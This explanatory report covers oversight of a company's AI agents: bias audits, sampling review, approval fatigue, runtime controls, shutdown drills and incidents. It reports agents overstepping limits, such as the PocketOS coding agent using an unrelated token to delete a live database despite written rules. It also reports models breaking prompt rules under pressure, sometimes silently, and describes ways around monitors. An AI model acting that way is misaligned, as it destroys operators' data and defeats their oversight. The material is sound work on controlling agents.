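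Koch and Wellbrock cite a study which found that a model that refuses to do something in text may still do it through a tool. If an agent's text and actions can differ in this way, an auditor should check what it did. Koch and Wellbrock also describe proposals for producing evidence that a safeguard ran before an action. For the screening agent, a record from the recruitment system that a named recruiter opened the application and confirmed the rejection would be better evidence than the agent's own statement that someone had.

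An explanation can still help a recruiter decide where to look. It becomes useful evidence once someone has compared it with the log and similar cases.

An appeal should go to a recruiter who did not make the first decision and who can put the applicant back into the process while the job is still open. Appeals alone will not show how often the agent is wrong. Say the agent rejects 1,000 people, 30 appeal, and the second recruiter reverses nine of those decisions. From appeals alone, the retailer might count nine mistakes. If it also reviewed 100 of the rejections, chosen at random, and found five mistakes, the likely total would be around 50, mostly among people who never appealed.

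### Whether required audits help

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that AI systems discriminate more because of missing process than because of technical difficulty. In their experience, nobody required a fairness check before deployment. They base this on their work at Eticas, which sells audits and has assessed more than fifty systems in twelve sectors. They don't report how many of those systems discriminated, or how many of the discriminatory ones were deployed without a check.

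The argument is plausible for the retailer, which never tested the screening agent on its own applicants. But pymetrics did have a process meant to remove bias from each model, and outside researchers in a study it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected were built to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact in use, so a check before deployment may be necessary but not enough.

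Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law doesn't require the tool to pass the audit. An employer can comply even if the published results show that the tool selects one group at half the rate of another, although other discrimination laws still apply.

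*Null Compliance* (2024) looked for these audits a few months after the law took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for information from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers identified 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

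The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The retailer could argue that its screening agent falls outside the law because a recruiter confirms each rejection, even if the recruiter nearly always agrees. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which an outsider usually can't check.

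Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but companies with bad results have a reason not to publish them. A low ratio could help someone sue, and a lawsuit may cost more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

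The audits that companies do publish may also miss bias because of the law's method. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and even different employers. Pymetrics's overall figures looked acceptable because its data was merged in this way. Auditors could also leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, and omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason. The evidence therefore can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

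Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller that covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so it could have inferred little from a low number of complaints about how many employers complied.

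The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), it now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and its commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and prepare their compliance records before the department contacts them. If the retailer hires in New York, it should at least be able to produce the most recent audit of its screening agent, the model version the audit covered, and its written reasons for any claim that the law does not apply.

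## Reviewing actions by people and by software

An audit may find an unfair rejection months after the job has gone to someone else. To stop a harmful action, or at least catch it the same day, a person or program has to check agents' actions as they happen. Van de Maele's claim that ad hoc oversight fails at scale is largely about this daily checking, and simple arithmetic can test part of it.

### How many reviewers the retailer would need

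Suppose the retailer had started with six agents, which together took 1,200 consequential actions a day. If each check took two minutes, checking every action would take 40 hours a day, the work of five full-time reviewers. Its 60 agents now take 12,000 actions a day, which would need 50 reviewers.

Both cases require five reviewers for every six agents, so checking every action is as uneconomic at a small company as at a large one. This part of the calculation doesn't support Van de Maele's argument. In practice, teams don't hire that many reviewers and check only some actions.

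If only 5% of actions need approval, six agents produce 60 requests a day, about two hours of work that the teams can share. Sixty agents produce 600 requests, enough work for 2.5 reviewers. A company with 60 agents can afford that, but somebody has to choose the right 5%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends basing the choice on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, much as IMDA does. Separate teams may choose very differently. The refund team sends large refunds to a manager, while the team whose agent pays suppliers might not require any approvals.

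The work will also be spread unevenly. If the screening agent rejects 150 applicants a day and a recruiter has to confirm each rejection, that agent accounts for a quarter of the 600 reviews. Reading a CV properly will probably also take more than two minutes.

Many developers limit how far an agent can go before a person steps in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Two-thirds can take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for at least some approvals.

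The researchers recruited many participants through their own professional networks and at events for agent developers, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The ten-step figure also measures only how often people could intervene, not how carefully they review the agent's actions.

A survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), found that 50.5% set limits on an agent in advance and 30.8% review its changes step by step. One interviewee complained that following an agent too closely turns "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI".

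### What a clean sample can hide

The retailer could instead check a random sample. Suppose a reviewer examines 300 of the day's 12,000 actions, which takes ten hours, and finds no violations. If 1% of all actions were violations, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 120 violations a day.

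The true number may be zero, but the sample can't show that. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after a clean sample is three divided by the number of actions checked. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the retailer would have to check 3,000 actions and find nothing wrong, which would take 100 hours.

At a company with six agents and 1,200 actions a day, if 300 checks found no violations, the day's total could plausibly be only about ten at most. The highest plausible rate is nearly the same at the larger company, but there it could mean more than a hundred people wrongly treated every day.

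Samples are much less informative under ad hoc oversight. Even if all twenty of the customer service manager's Friday refund conversations are fine, the agent could still be getting up to 14% of refunds wrong. If each of the 60 teams checked five actions a day, they would check 300 in total, but a team that found no errors in its five couldn't rule out a 45% error rate for its own agent. Someone would have to combine the teams' results under common rules, as with the departments' bias audits.

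Even a combined sample is better for estimating the company's overall error rate than for checking whether each agent works properly. Suppose one agent gets half of its 200 daily actions wrong and the other 59 make no mistakes. A random sample of 300 actions from all 60 agents would contain none of these errors on about one day in twelve. On other days it would typically contain two or three, and the reviewer would notice that they came from the same agent only if the records identified the agent.

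Reviewers also need to see more than the final result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. An agent could issue a correct refund and send the customer a polite email, but open three other customers' files along the way. Reading the whole log would reveal this but take longer than two minutes.

### How carefully people approve

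All of these estimates assume that reviewers recognise bad actions. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic. By default, it used to ask for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

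Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which classifies each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

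The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The test doesn't show how often the software blocks harmless commands. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so people would miss most of them even with a large improvement.

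If the retailer's managers did no better with large refunds than the testers did with a coding agent's commands, their approvals would prevent about $24 of the $332 expected daily loss, compared with $180 if they caught every error. Managers may well do better, because refunds arrive much more slowly than commands. The retailer can find out by occasionally putting a refund it knows to be wrong into the queue. If a manager approves eight out of ten of these, the approval step achieves little. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, likewise recommends measuring what people detect and whether they can repair the damage, rather than just checking that an approval button exists. It also points out that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible action is only notifying someone.

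What people review seems to matter too. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Reading a plan may feel more worthwhile because it describes the whole job. Disagreeing with a plan is also more a matter of taste. But someone who reviews only the plan can't catch a wrong account number in a later step. The retailer might have people approve plans for unusual jobs and let software check the details.

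Anthropic's earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but people who have used a coding agent hundreds of times within a few months are unusual, and they may give it harder tasks that need more correction.

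The same study examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not see what its customers' staff did afterwards. If the retailer's share were also 0.8%, people would have to approve only 96 irreversible actions a day, which would take about three hours. The retailer's real share is probably higher, since nearly half the actions in the study were in software engineering, where people can undo many changes.

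In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten changes to open-source projects. With reviews ordered by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the rise was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code by the end.

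Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The proposed changes did not get smaller either. But developers updated the agents during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and would have had less to comment on. Yu and colleagues consider declining scrutiny more likely but acknowledge that their data can't prove it. They suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals, both of which the retailer could easily try.

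### When agents share a fault or affect one another

The sampling arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) point out in *The CASE Framework* that agents built on the same model can fail together. Suppose an update causes 40 of the retailer's agents to confuse the day and the month in one of every hundred actions. Together they would make 80 such errors a day, but each team's agent would make only two.

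A team that checks five actions a day has about a 5% chance of seeing one of these errors that day. The chance that at least one of the 40 teams sees one is 87%, but that team will probably take it for a typo and correct it. If all the teams had to report errors to one place, somebody could notice after a few days that the errors all involved dates. Replacing the human checkers with software built on the same model might not help, because it could misread the dates in the same way.

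Agents can also cause trouble for one another even when each is working properly. The refund agent might record "faulty" as the reason for a refund whenever a customer's complaint is vague. The stock agent reads those records, classes a kettle as defective and stops ordering it, and a third agent cuts the price of the remaining kettles. The customer service manager could check every kettle refund and find that each customer was owed the money. Only someone who compared what the three agents did would see the mistake.

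Telukunta and colleagues classified documented failures of deployed agents and found that 82% involved more than one of four levels: a single agent, a group of agents, people working with agents, and all the agents a company runs. The percentage depends on how the researchers separated these levels, and complicated failures are more likely to be written up. Still, the finding suggests that a team looking only at its own agent will often see just part of what went wrong.

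### Rules that software enforces

If people can check only a small share of actions, software has to check the rest. A runtime control is a limit that software enforces while an agent runs, whatever the agent decides. A simple one might limit the refund agent to 40 steps per complaint. More useful controls depend on what the agent has already done.

Kaptein and colleagues write such a rule as a function:

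> π(A, P, s, Σ) = the probability that the next action breaks the rule

*A* is the agent, together with the facts in its register entry, such as its purpose and risk level. *P* is the path, or every step the agent has taken so far on this task. *s* is the action it now proposes, and Σ is a record that all the company's agents share. The result is a number from 0 to 1. Most practical rules return only 0 or 1, because they check yes-or-no conditions such as whether a manager has approved the payment.

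At every step, the model proposes an action and the software intercepts it before it is carried out. The software applies the rules, then allows, pauses or blocks the action. While an action is paused, the software can ask a person for approval or give the agent a hint about how to comply. It then logs the decision and updates its record of the path.

The refund agent shows why the path matters. It may read customers' payment histories, because it has to check whether someone has already received a refund. It may also email the courier company about lost parcels. Now suppose it handles a complaint in this order:

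| Step | Proposed action | Most sensitive data read so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the complaint | None | Allow |
| 2 | Look up the order | Name and address | Allow |
| 3 | Read the payment history | Payment details | Allow |
| 4 | Email the courier | Payment details | Pause |

The agent has permission for all four steps. But once it has read the payment details in step 3, it could include them in an email to an outside company, either by mistake or because a customer's complaint contained a hidden instruction to do so. The rule therefore pauses any email to an outsider after the agent has read payment details. If the agent had emailed the courier before step 3, the software would have allowed it.

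Ordinary access permissions can't express this rule because they don't depend on the order of the agent's actions. The retailer could remove the agent's access to payment histories or email, but then the agent couldn't do its job. A filter that searches emails for card numbers would catch some leaks, but it might miss a sentence saying the customer's last three payments had failed.

The software can keep a few values, such as the most sensitive data read so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval, and update them after every action instead of rereading the whole path. The shared record does the same across agents. If the refund agent passed the payment history to a marketing agent, a note in the record could prevent the marketing agent from sending the history outside the company.

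All this works only if every action has to pass through the check. Some vendors provide logs but no way to intercept their agents' actions. If the screening agent's vendor provides only logs, the retailer can detect violations afterwards but can't prevent them.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

It would be much easier to add a sentence to the refund agent's instructions telling it never to email outsiders after reading payment details. The model would then be less likely to propose such an email, but if it did, the harness would send it, because nothing between the model and the email system checks emails against the rule.

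Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how well models follow a rule in their prompt. Twelve models each played a purchasing assistant in a simulated company chat and recommended a supplier for printer toner. Three suppliers without an environmental certificate charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered within three days. Two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week. The prompt told the assistant to watch costs and mentioned a state regulation on purchases above $1,000.

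The researchers phrased the regulation as a command, a neutral statement or something optional, varied the fine for breaking it, and ran each combination 25 times. When they commanded the assistant to use certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still always complied, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 34% of the time and Gemma 4 only 48%. The cheapest certified supplier cost exactly $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so breaking the rule looked cheaper when the fine was unlikely. With a large and likely fine, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time.

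Deadlines had an even stronger effect. With a neutrally worded regulation and a small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time once an employee said the purchase was urgent. When the researchers added an instruction to follow all laws "regardless of user request", Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100% compliance, while the other models complied between 0% and 45% of the time.

Across all combinations of wording and fine, without any pressure from employees or managers, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These figures probably overstate how often the models broke rules, because in a third of the combinations the prompt said that certification was optional. An assistant that then chose a cheaper supplier was arguably doing what the company wanted. The results with a direct command are more convincing, although with 25 runs any single figure is quite uncertain.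 Companies can download and run ten of the twelve models themselves, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

Even so, a company couldn't predict a model's compliance from its benchmark scores, and adding one sentence about a fine completely changed some models' behaviour. If the purchasing system looked up each supplier's certificate and refused uncertified suppliers above $1,000, neither a fine nor a deadline would affect whether the rule was followed. The retailer could still let a named manager approve exceptions, which would appear in the records.

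In the experiment, the assistant mentioned the regulation it was about to break in 96% of 6,743 violations, so a reviewer who read every explanation could have found most of them. In the other 4%, it gave only reasons such as price or delivery time. Two of the four most compliant models had the highest shares of these silent violations, so a model that breaks fewer rules does not necessarily make its remaining violations easy to spot. Asking the assistants to double-check their choices also led many of them to correct a violation, which would be an easy safeguard for purchases that can wait a few seconds.

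### Where software rules fall short

Duties such as treating customers fairly still need a person's judgement, but another program can judge some of the actions that simple rules can't. Koch and Wellbrock cite research in which a tool that checks each step before an agent takes it reduced harmful actions by 65% on average. Anthropic's automated check, which also relies on a model's judgement, missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In a separate test with attacks designed to get past the check, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

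Even a good check can create a lot of work. Suppose that 12 of the retailer's 12,000 daily actions are wrong, and that the software stops 90% of those but also 1% of the harmless ones. It will stop about 11 wrong actions and 120 harmless ones. Reviewing them all would take a person a little over four hours a day, far less than the 20 hours needed to approve 5% of all actions. But only about one in twelve of the stopped actions is wrong, and a reviewer who has just released eleven harmless ones may well release the wrong one too. When a check in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent usually has to look for a safer way to proceed, which reduces the number of actions sent to a person for review.

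When several rules apply at once, the software might also block an action that no single rule would have stopped. Under the formula Kaptein and colleagues use to combine rules, ten rules that each have a 10% chance of being broken give a 65% chance that at least one is broken. The formula treats the rules as independent, so it overstates the risk when several of them respond to the same thing. Kaptein and colleagues also concede that today's scores measure how serious a concern is and haven't been checked against how often violations happen.

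The paper recommends running a new rule for a while before letting it block anything. The retailer could have the rule on emails to outsiders flag suspicious messages for two weeks, then review them. If 190 of 200 flagged emails were ordinary questions to the courier about parcels, the retailer could have the agent send such questions from a separate session without access to payment details. Two of the paper's three authors work at Kyvvu, which develops software of this kind, but the advice is sensible regardless.

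The checking software can also fail, so the retailer should decide in advance whether to stop all 60 agents or let them run unchecked when that happens. Kaptein and colleagues prefer stopping them wherever regulation requires the checks. A retailer might reasonably stop the agents that make payments but keep the one that drafts product descriptions running, since it can't publish anything.

An agent that can write and run its own code may also find a way around the check, for example by contacting the email system directly. The retailer can prevent this by running such code in a closed environment with no other route to its systems. Reading an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble is also becoming less dependable, because several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's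 AI Security Institute.

### Which failures a framework would prevent

A common framework helps most with problems that no single team can see or fix. It can require teams to sample actions in the same way and send the results to one person, who might then notice that 40 agents confuse dates. It can specify which actions need approval across the company, so that the agent paying suppliers doesn't escape review because its team is busy. Rules that depend on a record shared by all agents can work only if somebody has the authority to make every team use that record.

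Users can also turn off controls that nobody else manages. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point disabled permission requests or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A company can lock such settings for everyone, but it should give employees a workable alternative, since most of them probably changed the settings to get on with their work.

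Other failures would occur even in a company with an excellent framework. Managers can become less attentive when approving actions, whether company policy or their own team requires the approval. A well-designed sample can miss rare violations, and people still have to judge fairness. A framework can make these problems easier to measure, for instance by requiring every team to put test cases in its approval queue, but somebody then has to act on the results.

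Common rules also carry a risk, because a mistake by the central team in a rule that all 60 agents use can hold up every refund and supplier payment on the same morning. A bad rule that one team writes for its own agent usually affects only that agent. The retailer should therefore introduce a new rule on a few agents first and keep the old version ready.

Some evidence suggests that companies lose track of agents when they adopt AI quickly. In the survey of 3,600 decision-makers that Pogorelec describes, 25% of those whose companies had deployed or scaled AI at speed reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. The published results don't separate companies with a formal framework from those without one, so they can't show whether a framework would have helped.

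Van de Maele's claim therefore holds for only some kinds of oversight. Reviewing every action is impractical with six agents, but it is still practical to approve a well-chosen 5% of actions with 60. Checks by separate teams do get worse with scale, because the same small error rate harms more people and nobody sees the faults that agents share. A company could have this problem well before it has 60 agents if most of them run on the same model or read one another's records.

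## Stopping an agent and learning from failures

Reviewers and software checks will miss some harmful actions, so the retailer also has to be able to stop an agent and repair the damage. Somebody needs the authority to stop the agent and a technical way to cut off its access. The retailer needs a plan for unfinished work, a way to reverse the agent's actions, and a record investigators can use to work out what happened.

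### What to prepare

The refund agent's register entry lists three people who can stop it: the owner, the deputy and the IT duty officer. Each of them should be free to stop it on suspicion, without asking anyone. If the suspicion proves wrong, some customers wait a few hours for their money, which usually does less harm than letting a real fault continue while people debate it. Restarting the agent is less urgent, so the retailer could require both the owner and someone outside the team to agree to it.

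Cutting off access can take several steps. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, says administrators have to stop an agent in its product by hand, by disabling the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that issues its access tokens. Tokens the agent already holds keep working until they expire, unless administrators revoke them too. The refund agent's keys last 30 days, so if an officer disabled its account but forgot the keys, a thief who had them could pay out refunds for weeks. The retailer should also be able to make the payment service refuse every request from the agent, whichever key it uses.

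Stopping an agent may leave work half done. If a retailer stops its agent after it has marked an order as refunded but before it has sent the money, the customer gets nothing, even though the records show a refund. If the agent stops just after paying and later starts the task again, it might pay her twice. The retailer can prevent double payment by numbering each refund and having the payment service refuse to pay the same number twice.

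People also have to take over the agent's work. If a complaint takes ten minutes to handle by hand, a day's 200 complaints would take about 33 hours, a full day's work for more than four employees. Where a business can't tolerate an interruption, NHI Management Group, an industry group focused on machine and agent identities, recommends narrowing an agent's access in stages. The retailer might first remove the refund agent's permission to pay refunds but let it continue to read complaints and draft decisions for staff.

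According to TinyFish, the six security agencies that recommend a separate identity for each agent also advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Reversing an action is often easy if somebody has planned for it. The retailer could hold the screening agent's rejection emails for a day, giving a recruiter time to discover a fault and delete them. It should also keep backups where no agent can delete them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to the production server and reportedly erased months of work.

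Whoever stops the agent should save its instructions, memory and unfinished tasks before anyone resets it, because a restart may remove both the symptom and the evidence of what caused it.

### Stopping one agent or many

How much to stop depends on where the fault is.

| What has gone wrong | What to stop | What else this interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a mistake into the refund agent's instructions | The refund agent | Nothing, unless other agents need its records |
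| A thief has a key that eight agents share | The key, and therefore all eight agents | The work of seven agents that may be behaving properly |
| A model update makes 40 agents confuse the day and the month | All 40, or the new version of the model if the old one is still available | Two-thirds of the company's agents |

NHI Management Group advises starting with the narrowest stop that works reliably and then widening it. This suits cases where the fault clearly lies with one agent. But if money is disappearing and nobody knows which of eight agents is paying it out, the retailer should revoke the shared key first and investigate afterwards.

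Shutting down too much at once can itself do serious harm. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, which hosts other companies' software, and took its whole platform offline, according to a note added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) when the article was republished. No agent was at fault, but a retailer whose 60 agents all use one account with a model provider could lose them all in the same way. SANS Institute, a security training organisation, suggests that companies ask whether they could switch to computing capacity they control if their model provider refused to help during an incident.

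In IBM's survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East, 29% expected that by 2027 they would need the ability to halt agents across the whole enterprise at once, though some of the others may already have this ability.

### What a timed drill shows

The retailer can't know whether its preparations work until it tests them in drills. Telukunta and colleagues trace such drills to chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a running system to see whether its safeguards respond.

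For example, testers could submit a false $100 claim to the refund agent every two minutes, using test orders that pay into an account the retailer controls. They don't warn the team. The drill might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent pays the first false claim |
| 10:50 | A team member reads an alert about a jump in refunds |
| 11:05 | The owner is in a meeting, so the team member calls the IT duty officer |
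| 11:10 | The officer disables the agent's account |
| 11:40 | The officer discovers that an old key still works and revokes it, which ends the payments |
| 12:30 | The deputy has a list of all wrong and unfinished refunds |

The agent made 50 false payments, worth $5,000. If the officer had revoked the key at 11:10, the agent would have made only 35. If someone had read the alert after ten minutes instead of 50, that would have prevented another 20. A faster off switch would have prevented very few, because the officer took only five minutes to disable the account. The retailer should improve the alert and correct the shutdown instructions, then repeat the drill.

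One drill on a weekday morning is weak evidence of how the team would respond on a Saturday night, and the testers chose a fault that the alert could catch. A drill that begins with a manager telling the team to stop the agent doesn't measure detection.

SANS suggests two other timed exercises. In the first, someone picks a service account at random and finds out what it has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach, which can reveal dangerous permissions before anyone misuses them. In the second, the company actually replaces every credential.

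### Instagram's account recovery tool

In 2026, Meta took more than six weeks to notice a failure involving its AI support assistant, but responded quickly once it had. The assistant, introduced in March, could resolve Instagram users' account problems from start to finish, including resetting passwords, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that when a password reset link was sent by email, the system failed to check whether the address belonged to the account, so outsiders could receive links for other people's accounts. Meta says the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code.

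According to Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April and was discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. The filing lists 20,225 affected people. The true number may be lower, since the letter to Nebraska describes that state's figure as an upper bound that may include legitimate account owners. The intruders could have read direct messages and contact details, but Meta doesn't know what they saw. Two-factor authentication prevented them from logging in with a new password.

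Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the problem. It also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity. The Next Web reports that more users complained of losing their accounts the day after a spokesman announced a fix, and that hackers claimed the method still worked. Meta may therefore have taken longer to contain the problem than it says, although intruders could have taken some of those accounts before the fix. Meta promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar account recovery systems across its platforms.

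A formal framework could have prevented this if it had required a test in which someone requested a link to an address that wasn't on the account. Meta describes the missing check as a bug, so the designers presumably expected the check to work, and a risk assessment done on paper might have missed the problem. Monitoring would more certainly have shortened the breach. An alert for any link sent to an address not on file could have caught the first misuse in April.

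### PocketOS's database

An off switch could not have saved the database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments, because the company's coding agent deleted it too quickly. On 24 April 2026, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had trouble with a login while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's software. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the volume held the live database and that the deletion took about nine seconds.

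PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that nobody there knew it could delete data. Crane also complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway employee Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it did, but that the setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create. Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately.

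PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. Railway kept separate backups offsite, and it restored everything within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Much of the harm therefore came from the delay in finding someone who could use those backups.

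Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now have the same 48-hour delay as on the website. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of its tokens clearer.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but nothing enforced them when it called Railway's API. The agent later listed the rules it had broken, and Crane published the list as a confession. Railway's record of the request is better evidence of what happened.

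A framework would probably have prevented the deletion if it had required someone to test what each key could do. At a company this small, one careful engineer could have run that test without a framework. Crane told ABC News that he had thought the company was protected, which may explain why nobody checked.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer

In December 2025, Amazon cloud customers in one region of mainland China reportedly lost access for about 13 hours to Cost Explorer, which shows their spending on Amazon's cloud services. According to reports summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of its working environment. The Stack reports that four Amazon employees gave this account to the Financial Times.

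Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption and blames a misconfigured role, the engineer's set of permissions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. Amazon says the interruption affected no other service and prompted no customer enquiries. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

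Either account supports that change. If Kiro caused the damage, the role gave it the power to do so, and if the engineer caused it, a second person might still have noticed.

Amazon already had a formal process for learning from incidents, called Correction of Error, but it did not prevent this interruption. The process may have helped afterwards, because Amazon uses it even when customers notice nothing, and a company that investigated only customer complaints would have had no reason to examine this incident. A limit on the engineer's role, which a framework could have required, might have prevented the interruption.

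All three cases became public through news reports or a popular social media post, so they can't show how often deployed agents fail. Containment time also meant different things in these cases. Meta needed faster detection, while PocketOS needed a restriction beforehand or a quick recovery afterwards.

### Carrying a lesson to other agents

Suppose a fraudster persuades the retailer's refund agent to change a delivery address and send a gift card there, and the team fixes its agent in an hour. Under ad hoc oversight, probably nobody would do anything more about the incident.

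With a register, someone can search for other agents that can both change an address and send something valuable. If there are five, and the same fraud has a 5% chance of succeeding against each one in any month, independently of the others, the chance that it succeeds against at least one within a year is about 95%.

The incident report should therefore describe the permission and the missing check in terms that other teams can recognise. For example, "An agent could change an address and send goods there without a second check" could also apply to the agent that replaces lost parcels, whereas "Customer tricked the refund agent" sounds like a problem for customer service. The person responsible for the register can then have each of the five teams repeat the fraud as a test. If several agents fail, the retailer should change the common rule and repeat the test once the teams have applied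 it. If only the refund agent fails, a new rule for all 60 agents would cause delays for little benefit.

Teams that work alone have few reasons to do any of this. They may not know that another team's agent has the same permission or whom to tell, and they may not want to disclose a mistake.

A company that sees every failure can still miss the chance to use one customer's case to protect others. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same API, though nothing suggests that an agent was involved. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the website. The answer was accurate, but Railway didn't change the API until after the PocketOS case. If someone had asked which other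 customers could lose data this way, Railway might have added the delay in time.

Companies can also learn from incidents elsewhere. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives. Any company that had given a coding agent access to live systems could have responded to that report by checking its own keys and backups.

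### When an incident reaches the board

In IBM's survey, 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% responded by changing an AI governance policy or framework, which is about 32% of the whole sample. All of the organisations had at least 1,000 employees (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*), so the survey offers little evidence about small companies.

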